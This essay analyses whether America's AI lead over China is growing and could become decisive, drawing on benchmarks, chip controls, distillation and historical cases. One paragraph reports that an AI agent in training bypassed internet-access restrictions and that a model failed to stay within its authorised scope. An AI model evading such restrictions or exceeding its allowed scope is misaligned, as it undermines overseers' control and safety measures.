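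By December 2026 the usual estimate of China's overall lag had hardly changed. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at about seven. ChinaTalk takes its figure from Epoch, so it adds no evidence beyond Epoch's. Nobody has yet measured a nine-month lag, but Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, forecasts that the lag could grow that long if Chinese laboratories lose access to American chips and to the outputs of American models.

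### Why some reports find near parity

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, reported in its 2026 edition that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). China's DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent. On those figures, the American lead grew slightly in the year after DeepSeek-R1, though the Index also found that the two countries had traded first place several times.

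Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, used another ranking. It found a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent, which it also described as a record low.

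The gap between the same two models can be reported as a small percentage or as a lag of seven months. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 37 percent below GPT-5.5. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce the gap to 20 percent without changing either model's chance of success on any task. The AI Index's 2025 edition took its percentage from the same kind of scale, based on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

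Percentages of correct answers have a different problem, because no model can score above 100. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, CAISI reported scores of 96 percent for GPT-5.5 and 90 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap is only six points, but DeepSeek's model made two and a half times as many mistakes. As the best models approach 100 percent, followers seem to catch up even if the leader keeps improving in ways the test cannot measure.

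The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, widened in the second half of 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported that in June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. GLM-5.2 trailed by 9 points even though it had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of 18 points.

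The gap went from 9 points to 18 in five months. Some of the increase may be real, but Artificial Analysis changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model invents facts. The best Chinese model's score was lower in November than in June, which shows how much the scale had changed.

### What released models leave out

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Its author therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine months. The figure of two months is a personal estimate, but an upward adjustment is plausible. Epoch also warns that laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

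Delays in releasing models could also hide growth in the American lead. If American companies held models back for one month in 2023 and for three months in 2026, the real lead would have grown by two months even if the public lag stayed constant. No public series records these delays, so nobody outside the companies can check whether this has happened.

A second distortion comes from copying, because Chinese laboratories can train their models on the answers of American ones, and the resulting scores do not show how well they would do alone. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It calculates from the past relation between computing power and capability that this advantage should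 produce a lead of about 13 months, and that copying shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, to roughly the observed lag.

The calculation fits the data well, but there was little direct evidence about copying to calibrate it. ChinaTalk's author thinks followers gain more than 6.5 months, because they can also buy training data for less a few months later and learn which methods worked. But Epoch AI notes that open-weight models do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them on public ones. If so, the observed lag is shorter than the real one.

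American companies also held back some of their work in 2026, which complicates the figures further. In August OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent in training bypassed restrictions on internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

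A training pause and a shelved release affect the lead differently. If Chinese laboratories continue at their usual speed, a two-week pause across all American laboratories shortens a lead of about seven months by at most two weeks. A pause at one company may not shorten it at all, because the national lead depends on the best laboratory still working. OpenAI's September pause had no announced end date and could have a larger effect. But by late November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, so the best public American model was still improving.

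When a company holds back a finished model, its public score is lower but its ability is unchanged, and followers have less to copy. In ChinaTalk's example, copying gives Chinese laboratories six months of progress, and American laboratories begin to hold each model for six months longer before releasing it. The Chinese laboratories then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The public gap might shrink at first, but the real gap might stay the same or widen.

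ChinaTalk also considers a deliberate slowdown in which American laboratories use less computing power. Capability rises with each multiplication of computing power, so giving up a large share shortens the lead by less than one might expect. The Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, so halving American computing power would shorten the lead by roughly three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. This depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from following America, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

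### Chips, electricity, money and people

The American lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models, but its size depends on what is counted. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that about 75 percent of the AI supercomputer performance in their data was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China, a ratio of 5 to 1. Their data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world total in March 2025. The ratio of 16 to 1 compares the machines available to leading laboratories, wherever those machines are. Because the two ratios measure different things, they do not show that the American advantage tripled.

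Recent news suggests that the American lead is growing. The American government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware cites reports that Zhipu delayed its releases as a result. Leaders of Chinese companies also complain of a shortage of computing power. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* concludes from their remarks that China is unlikely to overtake the United States soon.

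But China is improving its own chips. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was catching up on a range of measures of computing power and data transfer, though major bottlenecks remained. DeepSeek is moving its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. The American lead also depends on allies, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

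A ratio of 16 to 1 in computing power would suggest a much longer lag than seven months. Copying is one explanation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives another, which is that a chip shortage affects a whole industry more than a single training run. A Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one excellent model and still lack enough to run many experiments or serve many customers. Much of the American advantage would then not show up in model scores. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have come close only through talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale copying. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and wants tighter controls, so its explanation needs independent support.

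China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that this matters little at present, because industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and spare power cannot replace missing chips and memory. Cheap power does help China run less efficient chips. If Chinese factories eventually made enough of those chips, electricity could become a real advantage, so Qian's argument is stronger for the next year or two than for the next ten.

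American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, according to AI Index figures reported by Caixin Global (2026). Comparisons of private investment understate China's effort because they leave out much of its state funding. Revenue is easier to compare. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. This is partly because the Chinese companies give models away. According to Chan's testimony, limited capital also constrains Chinese laboratories, as do export controls.

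The evidence on researchers is mixed. Qian cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. But *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg 2026) reports, citing the AI Index, that the number of experts moving to the United States has fallen to a low level. 80,000 Hours adds that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work.

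These findings are compatible because the researchers who moved to America years ago have mostly stayed, while fewer new ones are arriving. The United States would then keep its advantage for some time, but that advantage would shrink as the older researchers retired.

### Technology in general

Outside AI, the best-known evidence against a growing American lead is the *Critical Technology Tracker* of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. In the December 2025 edition, China ranked first in 66 of 74 technologies and the United States in the other 8. In the 2024 edition, which covered 64 technologies, the United States led in 60 from 2003 to 2007, but China led in 57 from 2019 to 2023.

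The tracker ranks countries by their share of the most-cited tenth of research papers in each field over five years. This measures influential research, which a country can produce in quantity without being able to make products based on it. Citation counts also favour large research communities whose members cite one another. In AI, China leads in publications but not in frontier models. Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index gives totals of 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, and a Chinese share of 41 percent of the top papers.

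The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth prefer to compare countries' earnings and military capabilities. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they examined the profits of the world's 2,000 largest companies. American companies ranked first in 74 percent of sectors and Chinese companies in 11 percent. In high technology, American companies took 53 percent of the profits and Chinese companies 6 percent. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), they had argued that economic size turns into military power much more slowly than it once did, because modern weapons take decades of accumulated skill to develop.

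Profits are also a biased measure, because they count toward a company's home country even if its products are made elsewhere. An American company that designs a phone and has it assembled in China earns most of the profit, while Chinese engineers learn how to run the factory. In a long war, that skill might matter more than the profit.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli explained why military technology in particular might be difficult to copy by comparing two attempts at imitation. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to match Britain's new *Dreadnought*. China, despite modern communications and spying, had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters. They argued that weapons have become too complex to copy with plans and components alone. A follower also needs laboratories, experienced engineers and years of trial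 and error.

Thomas Christensen argued in *Posing Problems without Catching Up* (2001) that a rival does not have to match the leader's best weapons. China could threaten American forces near its coast even with weaker technology, because it would be fighting close to home and might care more about the outcome. Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) compared China with past great powers and concluded that it was already a superpower. The Soviet Union was also a superpower, though its economy never equalled America's.

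These replies do not show that China leads. Brooks and Wohlforth do not claim that the American lead is growing, and they wrote in 2023 that American dominance had become only partial compared with the years after the Cold War. Their evidence supports hegemony, or a lasting lead, but premise 1 requires a growing one.

### Whether a general lead carries over to AI

If the Gillis are right, premise 2, the step from a general lead to a lead in AI, is truer of some parts of AI than of others. Making an advanced chip is like building a stealth fighter, because both depend on thousands of specialised steps that outsiders cannot learn from a plan. A trained model is a computer file, so it is easy to copy, and even a follower without the file can learn from the model's answers. One would therefore expect a long American lead in chips and a short one in models, as the figures show.

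American strength outside AI helps the country's lead in AI, mainly through money. Profitable companies can pay for data centres and high salaries before AI earns enough to cover the cost. But China leads in papers, electricity and robot installations and is still not ahead in frontier models, so general technological leadership is a poor predictor of leadership in AI when a country is short of one input, such as chips.

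The American lead in models may also fail to extend to robotics or influence abroad. Rogelberg reports that China still installs more industrial robots than the United States, and Davidson's route to economic dominance depends on robots. Cheap models may spread Chinese influence. ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article, reports a warning from Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security that the United States might keep the best technology but lose influence over much of the world. He worries that countries will find it hard to switch once they have built their systems on Chinese models.

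A follower's model is already good enough for many purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its growth. A lead only in harder tasks is worth less if most of the economic value lies in easier ones, but it could be worth much more if the harder tasks include automating AI research.

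The evidence up to December 2026 suggests that the American lead in AI has lasted and that the lag in public models has stayed roughly constant. Computing power is the area where the lead is most likely to be growing. In the table, "confidence" refers to the direction of change, because the size of several leads is certain but their trend is not.

| Measure | Latest figures | Direction of the American lead | Confidence |
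|---|---|---|---|
| Best public models, time lag | 7 months on average, 2023–2025; about 8 on CAISI's tests, spring 2026 | Roughly constant | Medium |
| Cybersecurity, time lag | 4–7 months in July 2026, against 6–10 through most of 2025 | Shrank, then unclear | Medium to July, low since |
| Open-weight against closed models (not a national measure) | 4 months in early 2026, against 3 in 2023–2025 | Slightly wider for closed models | Low |
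| Percentage gaps in test scores | 2.7% in March 2026, 6% in June, about 3% in October | Shrinking in some rankings, growing in others | Low |
| Unreleased models | Perhaps 2 more months | Unknown, possibly growing | Low |
| Computing power of leading laboratories | About 16 to 1 in late 2026 | Probably growing | Medium |
| Electricity generation | China about 2 to 1 ahead | No American lead; trend unclear | Low |
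| Revenue of leading AI companies | Six Chinese companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do | Large, trend unclear | Low |
| AI researchers | 87 of 100 stayed in America, 2019–2025; new arrivals falling | Probably shrinking | Medium |
| Influential research papers, all technologies | China first in 66 of 74 fields, December 2025 | Lost in most fields | High for papers, low for products |
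| High-technology profits | 53% American, 6% Chinese, 2023 | Large, no sign of growth | Low |

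## How followers catch up and whether a leader can stop them

Copying is probably one reason the best Chinese models trail by only about seven months, even though Chinese laboratories have far less computing power. Premise 3 requires the leader to gain a decisive advantage before diffusion erases the lead. But a follower usually needs more than an idea to catch up, and the leader can restrict its access to some of the other things it needs.

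### Channels of diffusion

Followers can learn from a leader most easily through what it publishes. A research paper describes a method well enough for other specialists to repeat it, and an open-weight release gives them the trained model itself. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and laboratories around the world adopted it. These laboratories still needed people who could fill in what the paper left out, and few of them had enough chips to train a leading model.

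Trade spreads technology because buyers can take products apart. In the essay for Forethought, Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining any copies at all of a chip, phone or robot. But an engineer who dismantles a chip learns how its parts are arranged but much less about how to make them. The follower still needs a factory, specialised machines and years of practice at producing chips with few defects.

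Staff who change employers take with them knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machinery from memory, but he needed an American investor and local craftsmen to do it. An AI researcher who moves to a follower likewise needs colleagues, data and computing power.

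Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, and others had it grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

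The follower must still supply a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each answer ran to 1,000 words, DeepSeek would have collected 150 million words, whereas developers use trillions in the main stage of training. Those answers could have taught a model particular skills but not built one from nothing. Anthropic did not measure how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice is unclear.

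Theft of a finished model would give the follower far more. A model consists of numbers called weights, and a trillion of them at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. The follower would get all the model's abilities without paying to train it, and the time lag would briefly fall to zero. But it would still need chips to run the model, and might not have the data and methods needed to build the next one. If the stolen model could do AI research, it would matter a great deal how many copies each side could run, and a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could run about a sixteenth as many.

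Even the news that something works helps a follower. Suppose ten methods look equally promising, only one works, and each takes a year to test. A pioneer who tries them one at a time needs five and a half years on average, while a follower who knows which one succeeded needs one year. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons before it answers, and published a graph showing that its results improved when it used more computing power per answer. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later, though it still had to work out the training method and pay for the computing power.

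### What followers needed in the past

Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Slater was one of many who evaded the rules. By 1913 the United States manufactured more than twice as much as Britain, and Germany had overtaken Britain too.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's explanation depends less on secrets. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries rise by adopting new technologies widely, even if someone else invented them. He focuses mainly on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which most industries can use. He rejects the older view that a country becomes dominant by being first in a few fast-growing industries.

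*Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), an IMF review of Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, reports that textiles accounted for only a small part of Britain's later rise in productivity and income per person. Cotton is nonetheless the usual example of British success. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding instead credits the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole British economy, which happened faster than in France or the Netherlands. Drezner (2025), in a review also titled *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, adds that British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers.

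Synthetic dyes show that inventing a technology first may bring a country little advantage. The English chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but German companies dominated the industry by the First World War. Germany's success in chemicals did not make it the leading economy, however. According to Ding, the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries and trained large numbers of engineers to use them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, another review of the book, describes a similar outcome for Japan in the late twentieth century. Japan was innovative in computing but did not overtake the United States, which had more software engineers and used computers in more kinds of work.

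If Ding is right, a country with slightly worse AI models could gain more from AI by using them in more factories and offices. That makes a lead in models less likely to produce a lead in wealth. But his evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions, in which economic rankings changed over decades. A few superhuman systems designing weapons might give a country a military advantage without wide adoption, and none of his cases involved anything like that.

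Nuclear weapons are a better test of how quickly a determined follower can copy a military technology. The first Soviet test, in 1949, came four years after the first American one. The attack on Hiroshima had proved that such a bomb would work, and the American government published a general account of the project within days. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed its design. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors to make the plutonium, and its first production reactor did not start until 1948. British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain did not test one until 1952, so knowledge was probably not the main obstacle.

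Unlike a stolen bomb design, a stolen AI model is a finished product, so a thief with enough chips can use it at once. A thief with very few chips is closer to the position of someone who has a bomb design but lacks the plutonium to build the bomb.

After the Second World War, Japan, South Korea and later China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. In Forethought's figures for 2022, output per person in Japan and South Korea was close to the American level, while China's was a little over a third of it. Catch-up growth usually slows as a country runs out of things to copy, so it can close most of the gap with the leader without putting the follower ahead.

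A country also needs reliable electricity, investment and trained workers to use much of what it is free to copy. Output per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, although most of the relevant knowledge has long been public. China has all three, so it is much more likely than most other countries to stay near the leader by copying. That could still be enough to make premise 3 false, because one strong follower can prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage.

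### Davidson's objection and the reply

Davidson explains his worry about diffusion by imagining that the United States has built AGI. The country would have abundant cognitive labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be elsewhere. Cognitive labour and these physical inputs are worth much more together than apart, so American companies could earn a great deal by selling AI services abroad.

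In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build new kinds of robots. If several American companies compete for the work, the factory owners may keep most of the profit. The robots are also in Germany, where they build the next generation. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the American lead in AI is large.

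The American government could forbid such sales, but it would have to block many separate deals that are profitable for American companies, and Chinese companies might take the lost business. Excluding other democracies to dominate them would also conflict with many Americans' values. Davidson thinks a government might block the sales anyway if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the country. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to act together against authoritarian countries by extending the existing controls on chips.

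He acknowledges gaps in his objection. American companies might buy up the foreign factories, or instruct their AI systems not to help anyone copy the new technology. Germany would then have robots on its soil but not much control over how to make better ones. It could still tax or seize them, so their location would matter as long as the German government could enforce its laws.

In the comments on the essay, one reader replied that diffusion would slow sharply during an intelligence explosion, because people leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If the leader's research runs at 100 times the normal speed and foreign engineers need a year to understand a new product, the leader makes a century of ordinary progress in that year. The leader would also become harder to spy on, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the important knowledge and no human employee could pass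 it on. The reader expected it to be easier to stop those systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. If AI makes invention 100 times faster, he argued, it should also speed up copying, which is normally easier because the copier starts with clues. He agreed that spying would decline, but he thought that open sales and publications spread more technology than spies do. They disagreed partly because the reader had assumed that only the leader would have superintelligence, while Davidson assumed capable AI on both sides.

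How much copying helps the follower therefore depends heavily on the gap between the two sides' AI. Suppose AI speeds up the follower's engineers tenfold and the leader's research 100-fold. The follower copies the product in about five weeks instead of a year, but the leader has made ten years of ordinary progress by then. If both sides work at 100 times the normal speed, the follower is only one ordinary year behind when it finishes. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead in a very fast intelligence explosion could make copying too slow to help.

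He also pointed out that followers might recover afterwards. Once software improvements slow, a follower six months behind soon has AI almost as good as the leader's. If factories and robots take years to multiply, followers still have time to copy the leader's physical technology. The reader expected the industrial expansion to happen so quickly that the leader would by then have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity. Nobody has observed either kind of expansion, so the disagreement rests largely on guesses about how fast robots could build more robots.

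Suppliers can also delay a leader that is not self-sufficient. The chip-machine maker ASML might refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and deal with the follower instead. The reader answered that a superintelligent system could buy the company, steal its data or outbid it for its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies already keep important knowledge on computers with no internet connection and in employees' heads. The leader might still replace ASML eventually, but a delay of several months would use up much of a six-month lead.

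### Hanson and Yudkowsky on isolated projects

Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a similar question online in 2008. They disagreed about whether a single project could improve its own AI so quickly that it would get far ahead of the rest of the world, whose members trade and share their discoveries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

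Hanson imagined a company that develops tools for making better tools, keeps its main improvements to itself and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The nearest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which deliberately built tools to help it build better tools and demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood the future of computing better than almost anyone, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, while an isolated project has to find them all itself.

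Hanson made the point more generally in his 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky*, which he quoted in the debate. He argued that futurists tend to imagine space colonies, factories and AI systems that need little from outside. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade also improve and stay far ahead. He also thought that information had come to leak more easily over history. No trace remains of any competitor to the first successful form of life, but the gains from farming and industry were shared much more evenly.

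Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's example lacked the most important feature of AI. When an AI improves itself, the improved AI does the next round of work, whereas Engelbart's tools helped his staff without changing their brains. Yudkowsky also doubted that specialisation always wins, noting that an ordinary computer did most of its work on its own processors and did not send hard problems to distant specialised machines. That example is now out of date, since most people use AI that runs on specialised chips in distant data centres.

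Yudkowsky described three possible "tech landscapes":

- On a smooth landscape, nobody can dominate even if participants share nothing.
- On a somewhat steep landscape, a participant who stops sharing can pull ahead by building on its own discoveries, but sharing prevents this.
- On a landscape with cliffs, one further discovery may let a participant take over the world, even if everyone has shared everything up to that day.

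Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged on the somewhat steep landscape and AI on the one with cliffs. Hanson wanted a separate argument for this. He warned that people can make any technology a winner-takes-all contest by expecting others to treat it as one, and that governments have wasted a lot of money on supposed races. Yudkowsky replied that expectations could decide the outcome only on the somewhat steep landscape.

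AI development since 2008 looks more like Hanson's description. Large teams have combined many small improvements, bought chips from a worldwide supply chain and seen competitors match their results within months. But this doesn't rule out a sudden leap, because Yudkowsky's account allows for any amount of ordinary progress beforehand. The most relevant evidence would be an AI system that keeps improving rapidly without new chips, outside research or human help. As an exception to his own view, Hanson accepted that one group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the last breakthrough needed to simulate human brains on computers when computers were already much cheaper than workers.

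### The leader's tools

A leader can try to close each channel separately. Companies can publish less, hide a model's reasoning and release products later. They can also store the weights on isolated computers and let fewer employees see them. These measures slow copying, but they prevent a company's researchers from learning from outsiders, and tight internal security makes it harder for its teams to share results.

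A company that sells to millions of customers has difficulty restricting who they are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers provide access through large networks of accounts and replace the ones Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In response, Anthropic detects suspicious patterns, checks identities more strictly and shares technical information with competitors. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for ordinary customers. These measures are likely to reduce followers' access, but a company cannot cut them off entirely if it wants to keep selling its model.

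Gradual decoupling goes further: the leader slowly replaces foreign suppliers and customers with domestic ones. This increases the leader's share of world output only if it slows followers more than it slows the leader. Suppose both economies would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year, and decoupling reduces this to 28 percent for the leader and 24 percent for the follower. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's then rises by about 3 percent a year and takes about 22 years to double. Decoupling would have to hurt the follower much more than this to matter during a short intelligence explosion.

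### Whether chip controls slow China

Export controls on chips restrict something the follower needs for nearly every way of catching up. A Chinese laboratory can read American papers, hire American staff and distil American models, but it needs chips to use what it learns. Chips are also easier to control than ideas, because few companies can make advanced ones and each sale leaves records. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023, after Chinese companies had ordered chips through affiliates abroad.

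Renting chips abroad remained a large loophole. A laboratory in Beijing can send its training program to a data centre in Malaysia and receive the finished model over the internet, without any chip entering China. On 16 November 2026 the American government issued a rule against this (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). Foreign data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements because the government considers these countries likely smuggling routes.

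According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives such a company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. It also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later uses them for this purpose. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Leading laboratories train their models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule allows enough computing for small projects but not for training a frontier model. The rule depends heavily on data centres finding out who owns their customers.

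There is good evidence that China cannot yet replace what it has lost. Huawei's next AI chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best. Huawei's Eric Xu admits in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian trade report, that the company cannot make enough chips to meet demand even in China.

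Another obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need to receive data quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make it in volume, and American rules stop the three main foreign suppliers from selling it to China. The Chinese company CXMT has reportedly begun early production of one type. Huawei designs its own but does not disclose who makes it.

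There is also good evidence that the controls have encouraged substitutes. HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors* reports that DeepSeek is training its next leading models on Huawei chips, and that Alibaba's chief executive has confirmed the use of the company's own chips for its next models. According to ServerNews, Xu claims that Huawei's AI chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. He has an interest in saying so, but Nvidia's small sales there make the claim more plausible. At the end of 2025 the American government announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but this did not restore the market Nvidia had lost. Sales since then have brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, partly because the Chinese government had begun steering companies towards domestic chips.

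*US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claims that years of US chip controls have accelerated China's progress towards an independent industry. It cites a 123 percent rise in quarterly profit at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. That figure is weak evidence about the effect of controls, because demand for chips has risen almost everywhere during the AI boom. China was also spending heavily on domestic chips before 2022, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

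The controls can slow Chinese laboratories at first and strengthen Chinese chipmakers over time. According to HeadTopics, Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia told reporters that the November rule had acutely affected the training of large models, while the founder of an education company said that application developers had hardly noticed it. Most of these developers use models that others have already trained.

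Premise 3 depends heavily on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, Chinese factories will probably still be short of advanced chips and memory, and export controls will have helped the American lead. If it takes fifteen years, Chinese chipmakers will have had a protected market and a strong reason to improve for most of that time. The controls could then have deprived American companies of their Chinese customers and done little to keep China behind.

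## What makes an advantage decisive

Chip controls can prolong a lead, but even a long lead may not be decisive. Bostrom defined a decisive advantage as one that would let its holder dominate the whole world, and he set no minimum size for it. Whether a particular lead is decisive therefore depends on what everyone else could still do to resist.

### What the definition requires

World domination is harder than world destruction. Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States as a functioning country, but it could not make Americans obey Russian laws. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that domination might require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. It also says that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be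 enough today.

An advantage is decisive only if its holder can overcome all its opponents together. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. According to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a state would have a decisive advantage if it could disable every other country's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A country that could disarm China but not Russia would be superior to China but would not have a decisive advantage.

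Governments make a political judgement about how much damage is unacceptable. One might accept the loss of a city in order to rule the world, while another might refuse to risk a suburb. Two leaders with identical weapons could therefore reach different but correct conclusions about whether they had a decisive advantage.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) proposes a stricter test, under which an advantage is decisive only if its holder can effectively counter every possible move by its opponents. A state that could stop 99 of a rival's 100 missiles would fail this test if it had no way to counter the last one. The test may be too strict, because a rival with one missile left might surrender. But it is useful for checking a claimed route to domination, because one move that the state cannot counter is enough to put the claim in doubt.

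Time matters as well. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, asks how much time someone controlling a superintelligence would have to gain the advantage. A rogue employee might have a few hours, and the leaders of a military coup a few days. A government would have longer, but if its plan needs three years of construction and its closest rival is seven months behind, the rival will have equally good AI long before construction ends.

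Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on who controls the systems. In *Superintelligence 7*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) points out that copies of an AI system could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many separate companies and governments controlled the copies. Most technologies have spread this way.

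The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is a useful test of these distinctions. In the discussion below the guide, JoshuaFox argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities with its first few weapons and quickly building more. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing vast territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and that losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe.

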